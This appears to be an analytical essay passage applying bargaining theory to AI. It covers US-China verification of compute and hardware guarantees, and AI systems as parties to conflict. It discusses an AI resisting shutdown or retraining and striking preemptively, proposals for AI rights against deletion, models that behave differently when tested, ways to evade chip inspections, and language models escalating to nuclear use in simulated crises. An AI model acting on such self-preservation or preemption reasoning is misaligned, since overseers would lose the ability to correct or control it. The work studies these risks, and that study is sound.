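States have bargained over industry before. In 1951 France and West Germany, with their neighbors, put coal and steel under a common authority, partly to make another war between them impossible. Chadefaux notes that the authority could impose fines but had no force to collect them, though its monitoring would still have given early warning of rearmament. This precedent counters the objection by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) that arms control suits weapons that can be counted and capped, whereas AI is an industrial contest over computing power, chip plants, talent and energy. But France and West Germany shared a powerful protector in the United States, while the United States and China have no comparable protector.

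Compute is the part of AI most like coal and steel, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Data centers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without revealing what the work was. Both countries could keep building AI, but each would have warning of what the other was doing.

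The talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963 suggest how such an agreement might fail. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspections on the ground. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, and in the Soviet case how much spying it would risk, rather than a scientific estimate. Opponents also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern, though nobody knew how practical this was. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

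An agreement on compute might similarly cover large, visible training runs and leave out whatever is hard to see. Such an agreement could be worth having, but the omissions may matter more than they did in 1963, because counting large training runs would miss both better algorithms and the gains from having a finished model use more computing power on each problem.

Better monitoring technology will not necessarily make agreement easier. Daley points out that AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run will also be good at working out a laboratory's schedule or a country's bottlenecks from the same records. The inspected country then releases less data, which leaves more doubt, so skeptics on the other side demand more access. Daley wants records that reveal compliance and as little else as possible. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks,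 but not against a determined government.

Joint technical work could narrow some of these disagreements before formal talks begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later went into the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban, but that pace is far too slow for AI. Speed also matters once an agreement is in force, because detecting a forbidden training run gives no warning if the model has already been finished and copied.

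The leading country must also want the agreement. Daley expects it to accept monitoring if it thinks its lead is temporary, since it may soon need the warning that monitoring provides. If it expects a small lead to become permanent, monitoring would only help its rival react in time.

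## Promises not to use an AI advantage

Suppose the United States will gain a decisive lead in AI whatever China does. China might still choose not to attack if the United States could bind itself in advance not to abuse that lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do so, a strategy they call "restraint". China fears what they call "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival.

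A promise not to trample a rival might satisfy one that fears destruction, but not one that fears decades of bad bargains, as B does in the running example.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter the United States today may mean little to it once it is dominant. Suppose again that B gets half the stake each year if A holds back and a tenth if A abuses its lead. The extra 0.4 of the stake each year is worth 8 times the annual stake to A, so the penalty must be at least that large to deter A. If AI has since made the stake ten times as valuable, a penalty that seemed sufficient when A made the promise is only a tenth of what A would gain.

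The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that a state's aims may change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones. No government has held an advantage like this, so a leader's past conduct is weak evidence of what that leader would do with one.

In Patell and Guest's formal version, B attacks if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from abuse. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, B loses 0.1 by fighting and 0.4 if A abuses its lead, so it attacks when the chance is above 25 percent. If war would destroy 60 percent of the stake, the threshold is 75 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that each new administration would abuse the lead, the chance that at least one of the next three would do so is 27 percent. That is above the 25 percent threshold, although B would care somewhat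 less about abuse that came later.

### Signals and penalties

A state can try to make its promise believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest use Quek's four categories of such costly signals.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Does it make abuse less attractive to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would embarrass leaders who broke it | Yes |
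| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base abroad to show that it will defend an ally | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes |

Sunk and installment costs can at most show B what A intends, and here they don't do even that. An aggressive A gains more than a restrained A from avoiding an early war, because it also expects to dominate B later. It will therefore accept any cost that a restrained A would accept, so B can't use these costs to tell which type it faces.

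Tying hands can change A's incentives if somebody will punish a broken promise. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that threats work only when the target also believes that complying will bring restraint. Myerson, in *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence*, argues that a great power needs a reputation for restraint as well as for resolve. Such a reputation is valuable to a country that needs other countries to cooperate, but a dominant United States might not need their cooperation. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the voters benefited. Patell and Guest expect that breaking a promise would still do some damage to the country's reputation, but doubt that this would be enough to deter it.

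Their appendix analyzes a separate game for each of the four signals. In each game, A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B knows only the odds. After A signals, B decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to abuse it. With sunk or installment costs, no signal can show B whether A is restrained or aggressive. With tying hands or reducible costs, peace is possible if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive A's gain from abuse. B usually still can't tell which kind A is, but it can wait because neither kind would abuse the advantage.

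The games assume that A's intentions are hidden, but the result about penalties doesn't depend on this. If B knew that A was aggressive, a large enough penalty would still reassure B, and a sunk cost still would not. Between fully informed rivals, therefore, only measures that make abuse less attractive or impossible are useful.

### Taking away the option

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make trampling impossible or extremely difficult. For example, the United States might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to even when their operators ask.

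The United States could try to make such a promise by having AI developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave. But training doesn't reliably make models follow their specifications, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. China could read a published specification, but to trust the promise it would also need to know that American models followed the specification, that nobody had retrained them since, and that no secret model existed. To rule out a secret model, it might have to track much of the computing power in the United States.

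Limits built into chips would be harder to remove. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to chips that check what each chip is doing and can enforce agreed rules. The mechanisms would sit inside an enclosure that even a government would struggle to break into. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop. The United States could try to get around the limits by tampering with the mechanisms or secretly making chips without them.

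Inspectors would catch large-scale tampering more easily than small-scale tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests closely examining one in a thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of them. If only one device had been compromised, they would have a 0.1 percent chance of examining it, and one may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

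China might reject such a guarantee even if it trusted the hardware. If China let the United States advance on the condition that Washington not build known threats to China's nuclear forces, China could be far behind by the time unforeseen threats appeared, and too weak to renegotiate. It might therefore prefer to use its leverage early and insist on limits that preserve the balance of power. The United States would be much less willing to accept such limits.

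A guarantee about AI systems may also not cover what people do with the systems' discoveries. A model that refuses to plan an attack could still help with research that leads to a new weapon, or help build a successor that has no such guarantee. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee, but warn that this could make mistakes hard to correct and lock in bad principles as well as good ones.

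### Rules inside the government

Internal procedures need less new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, limit access to models that lack safeguards, and increase oversight of special access programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive weapons projects. It could also give Congress more say over a first strike. A president can replace officials and rewrite many internal rules, but would need Congress to repeal a law. China could see who held office and read the laws, but could not tell whether a classified program followed them.

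Presidents have also interpreted existing laws narrowly. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who uses force without authorization to report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities". A 2014 bill would have required consultation over significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A first strike using AI might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

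Patell and Guest would also tighten the rules that let a president conceal covert action from most of Congress. They acknowledge that such reforms could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for weapons developed with AI, China might conclude that the Pentagon expected to have those weapons soon.

### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest's more forceful proposals would require the United States to give up some control over its own assets. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today.

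In an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose the deposit if it broke its promise. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing American AI chips abroad indefinitely, in a country that could seize or destroy them, while letting Americans use them remotely. Inspectors could count the chips. But the United States could build enough replacements at home to make the loss bearable, or retake the chips by force. To retake them, the United States would have to strike the host country at about the same time as its own main target.

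Even a temporary deposit could help if China expected to catch up. China would need protection only until it caught up, or until the two countries had negotiated something more lasting.

Active shields are weapons that their owner can use only for defense. They might fire only after an enemy attack, or disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. American nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorized use, but these restrain individuals, not the government. The United States could defeat an active shield by removing the lock or feeding the weapon false evidence of an attack. It could also keep enough ordinary weapons to attack without using the shields. China would have to inspect the shields and be confident that they made up most of the American arsenal.

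The sides would find it difficult to agree on when the weapons may fire, since each would prefer conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. Geographic limits should be easier to trust, because a weapon can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

Automatic degradation would disable or destroy important American assets if there were credible evidence of an American first strike. For example, a switch might cut power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly. After a complaint of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

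China could test the switch if the United States allowed it, but it might forge evidence of an attack to disable American forces. If the United States could override the switch to prevent this, it could do the same after a real attack. The United States could also build replacement systems without a switch, unless the agreement treated that as a violation and China could detect it.

### When the rival is unsure

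Patell and Guest think that if rivals were sure the United States would become dominant and would want to trample them, only a combination of many policies and technical breakthroughs might make restraint credible. They are more hopeful about conditions they consider realistic, in which a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would abuse it. They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other ways to prevent a war, but don't claim that it is the best one.

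Weak measures can be enough to prevent an attack when a rival has all three doubts. Suppose B sees a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that A will get it if it is, and an 80 percent chance that A would then abuse it. B's overall risk of suffering abuse is 34 percent, so B attacks if it tolerates a risk of at most 25 percent. If A's promises and procedures reduce the chance of abuse to 50 percent, the overall risk falls to 21 percent and B waits. But if B were certain that A would gain the advantage, the same measures would leave a risk of 50 percent, and B would attack.

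China seems to have some of these doubts. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, most reports indicate that Chinese experts don't currently think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. The essay also says that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to solve the problem, but that pledges could be a basis for further measures.

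Uncertainty can therefore prevent a war that full knowledge would cause. Suppose A is certain to gain the advantage, and B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is aggressive. B waits, because the risk is below 25 percent. If B could learn A's true intentions, it would attack whenever A was aggressive, so the chance of war would rise from zero to 20 percent. But B would get 0.48 of the stake on average instead of 0.42, because it would no longer wait for an aggressive A to use its advantage. Knowledge makes war less likely, however, when B starts out more suspicious. If B thought A equally likely to be aggressive or restrained, it would always attack without knowing A's intentions, but only half the time if it knew them.

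Some of this uncertainty would remain under complete information, since neither country knows whether a decisive advantage is possible or who will be president in ten years. But doubts about what AI can do may fade as it improves, and measures that were once reassuring enough might then no longer prevent an attack.

### Using AI to check or enforce promises

AI could make a state's promises less credible. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that an official ordered to break a treaty might refuse, leak the order to the press or fear prosecution. An AI agent loyal only to its government would have little reason to do any of these. In experiments, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

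The article proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for relevant provisions, estimate the chance of a violation, and refuse if that chance was too high. If armies and ministries depended on such agents, a new leader would find it harder to break a predecessor's promise. This would help with the type shift problem only if the leader could not replace the agents.

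The agents would also have to interpret treaties well. AI-written arguments in a 2025 international law competition earned average to superior scores, but judges found their substantive analysis weak. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached a decision, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. An agent might interpret a treaty as binding states but not software, though the treaty could prevent this by naming the agents it covers. Rivals would still have to check that the agents in use were the ones they had agreed on, and they might struggle to trace a cyberattack to an agent that broke the rules.

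AI could also act as an inspector. Coe and Vaynman found that states often resist inspections because inspectors learn too much, but an AI could examine secret material and report only whether the state was complying. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable model can act as a trusted third party if it retains no information and the parties restrict what it can reveal. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models in secure hardware so that several parties can verify what the model did.

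Neither paper's system has been tested against a government determined to cheat on an arms agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Building the verification device together would not remove the danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that one side could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. One possible safeguard is for each side to supply its own security chip and for the device to shut down if the two chips disagree.

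Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing secrets, but the tools are still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot running on a single rack of Nvidia chips.

Chips that enforce agreed rules would bind states more firmly than any inspector could, especially if the chips accepted new rules only when all or most of the participating states had signed them. A new American president could not then unilaterally cancel the rules on chips already in use. But a state that secretly found a way around the rules might refuse to sign any correction, leaving only its rivals bound. The AI-run enforcement force that Forethought suggests would have a similar weakness if one state secretly controlled it. The force would also have to be strong enough to defeat the leading state, so the rivals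 would need to build it before that state became dominant.

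## Conflicts in which AI systems are themselves a party

So far the parties have been states and companies, which own AI, compete for it or use it to check each other. Bargaining theory requires two sides that want some of the same resources, can anticipate each other's choices and can harm each other, but they don't have to be human.

### People and an AI with its own aims

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that people and AI could become two sides in such a conflict. The argument concerns AI systems with roughly human-level power, aims that conflict with people's, and the ability to reason strategically. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have nothing to bargain with people about, just as people don't bargain with ants.

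In the running example, AI corresponds to A, the side about to grow stronger, and people correspond to B. Goldstein expects AI to keep gaining strength because more data and computing power reliably improve it, because some abilities appear suddenly, and because AI may increasingly improve itself. People therefore have B's usual reason to attack early, which here means shutting the AI down. The AI can foresee this and may try to act first.

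People's promises to AI systems are no easier to believe than AI systems' promises to people. A company could promise never to switch off or retrain an AI system, but it could lawfully break that promise because current law treats the system as its property, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out.

People and AIs would bargain over some things that also affect their power, as control of the Golan Heights does. An AI that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later dispute, and so are people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. That may be too pessimistic, since Fearon showed that a series of small concessions need not end in war. But small concessions are safe only if people can see how much each one adds to the AI's power, and Goldstein notes that AI abilities are hard to measure.

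Goldstein treats AI as a single party whose strength grows over time. AI systems could perhaps cooperate by pooling money or going on strike, and they could fight as insurgents without a government. But a company usually replaces a model with a newer one, which may have different aims. The older model gains nothing from the newer one's strength, and its own power ends when the company retires it. A model with its own aims would then be in B's position, with a reason to act early even if it would probably fail.

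The growth of AI also depends on people's choices. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. If people could keep to such limits, this cause of war would largely disappear. But they may not, because companies and states can't trust each other to slow down. The commitment problem between people and AI is therefore partly a result of the commitment problem among people.

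There may be nothing to bargain over, because an AI system today owns nothing and its earnings belong to its owner. Salib and Goldstein mention tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, but they consider today's systems too weak for a real contest with people, who can switch them off. For now, a company that dislikes what a model does can also replace it.

### Would property rights keep the peace?

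Salib and Goldstein expect this legal position to become dangerous as AI grows more capable. In their model, which uses illustrative payoffs, people and an AI each choose whether to attack. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by people.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

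People and the AI face a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI with legal penalties won't deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A right not to be deleted might help, but only within narrow limits. Suppose people keep control of the AI and put it to work, but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting back. People prefer this to leaving the AI alone, since they would then get 3,000. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because it benefits the AI at their expense.

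Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would not help, because the courts might not survive an attack to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack, so both sides have a reason to keep trading.

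This calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, one trade a year forever is worth only 60 today, so attacking is far better. One trade a day is worth about 21,000, so peace is better. The proposal therefore depends on trade being large or frequent compared with what an attacker could seize.

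Peace sustained by repeated trade also depends on neither side knowing when the trading will end. If both knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack then. Expecting this, each would attack earlier. A model that knows its retirement date is in this position. Giving AI systems the right to sue for damage might prevent the problem if it kept companies from destroying old models, but companies would then have to keep systems they no longer wanted.

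Even when peace is better for both sides, each has reason to keep it only if it expects the other to do so. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each, a side should refrain from attacking only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to refrain too. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would itself show the AI that people intended to cooperate.

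They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. But neither community was about to become far more capable than the other.

### When the AI no longer needs people

An AI much stronger than people might have no reason to honor its contracts with them. Salib and Goldstein accept this for an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing and do every task without their help. They argue that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could do both. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by paying them to maintain its data centers, as long as this freed it for more valuable work.

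That shows why an AI might prefer trading with people to ignoring them, but it might still prefer to take what they own. Suppose that in the running example trade adds 0.3 of the stake per round while peace lasts, and both sides are very patient. People can get 0.40 by fighting now. If the AI's chance of winning then rises to 0.9, it can secure 0.72, which leaves people up to 0.58 of the larger total of 1.3. This is more than they can get by fighting, so peace is possible. Without trade it would not be, because people would be left with at most 0.28.

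If the AI could instead win for certain and without damage, it could secure the whole original stake. People would keep at most 0.30, so they would do better to attack before the AI reached that point. Trade therefore lets the two sides stay at peace through a larger power shift, but not an unlimited one.

Property might also help an AI gain strength, since the AI could use it to buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would let the AI keep its rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more able to harm people. They would also deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. These limits may contribute as much to peace as the trade does, and people would have to be able to enforce them.

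### AI systems that read each other's programs

Two AI systems might be able to make promises that people and states can't, because an AI could in principle show another AI the procedure it uses to make decisions. A government can show its rival a treaty, but not how it will decide whether to obey it.

Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then betray it.

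The same method could prevent a war over shifting power. In the running example, A could run a program that would never demand more than half the stake, even after A grew stronger. If B could read the program and be sure that A would keep using it, B would expect 0.50 from peace and 0.40 from war, so it would have no reason to attack.

As with limits built into a state's AI models, A would have to prove that it was running this program and could not get around it later. That would be hard with today's AI, because even its developers understand little of how it reaches decisions. DiGiovanni's 2026 essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, as one possible way to verify commitments. The essay doesn't assume that AI systems will be able to read each other's code.

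DiGiovanni focuses more on what happens before two AI systems have seen each other's commitments. In the model, neither has private information in Fearon's sense, and every commitment is fully credible. Each can commit early, wait to learn what the other has done, or prepare better strategies. Once each knows which program the other has chosen, the programs bargain. If one has committed to taking at least 50 percent and the other at least 70 percent, they can't agree, and each does what it committed to do in that case, which may be to fight.

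An AI might take this risk because committing first can force the other to give way. Suppose two AIs dispute a stake worth 1, and war is worth 0.40 to each. An AI that commits to demanding 0.58 gets it if the other is still flexible, leaving the other with 0.42. If both are flexible, they split the stake evenly, and if both demand 0.58, they fight. Demanding 0.58 is the better choice unless the other is more than 80 percent likely to do the same. If each makes the demand with 80 percent probability, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and they fight 64 percent of the time.

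Both sides know all the payoffs in this example, and neither is growing stronger. This is the miscoordination that Clifton describes, and a greater ability to commit can make it worse.

Waiting to see what the other side does is not always safe for an AI, because if the other side knows the AI is watching, it has a reason to commit first. DiGiovanni notes that an AI might deliberately stop receiving information to show that an early demand could not influence it. If both sides do this, each may commit without seeing the other's demand.

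Two programs could include a rule for avoiding a fight when their demands clash, such as splitting the stake evenly. This works only if both programs contain the rule, and an AI might leave it out in the hope that the other AI would give way.

DiGiovanni's essay describes how such conflicts could arise but doesn't estimate how often they would. It also leaves out reputation and developers' choices. Developers could train their systems to favor equal splits or to wait before making demands, though a developer might also expect to gain from building a system that bargains harder.

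### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models have already faced each other in games where they could announce their intentions but not bind themselves to carry them out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

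In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, usually on a limited scale. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

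No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing, although bargaining theory predicts that a losing side would concede something to avoid further damage. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and enough territory won the game. Concessions could not lead to a peace agreement, so these games don't show that the models would reject a good one.

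The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched their announcements about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini's did half the time. Claude matched 84 percent of its announcements when the stakes were low, but when it chose more extreme actions, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. A false announcement could damage a model's reputation but could not mislead its opponent about that turn, because in Payne's detailed description of the rules, each side sees the other's announcement only after both have acted.

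Two of the seven scenarios concerned a power transition, with one state rising and the other declining. Payne found that in every one of these games, models produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. The instructions came close to telling them to do so, since they included a warning to the declining state that backing down would bring further challenges. Payne describes no rule that made the rising state stronger as the game went on. The models could repeat the argument for preventive war, but the games do not test whether a larger power shift would make them more likely to fight.

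In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. The deadline may have removed its reason for restraint, as a known last trade does in Salib and Goldstein's model. But the scenarios with deadlines also described graver threats, and Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

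There were only 21 games, so a few different results would change many of these figures, and newer models may behave differently. Payne assigned the aims of the leaders the models played, so the games are weak evidence of whether an AI would fight for aims of its own. They are more relevant to governments that use language models for advice in a crisis. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it a cautious adviser.
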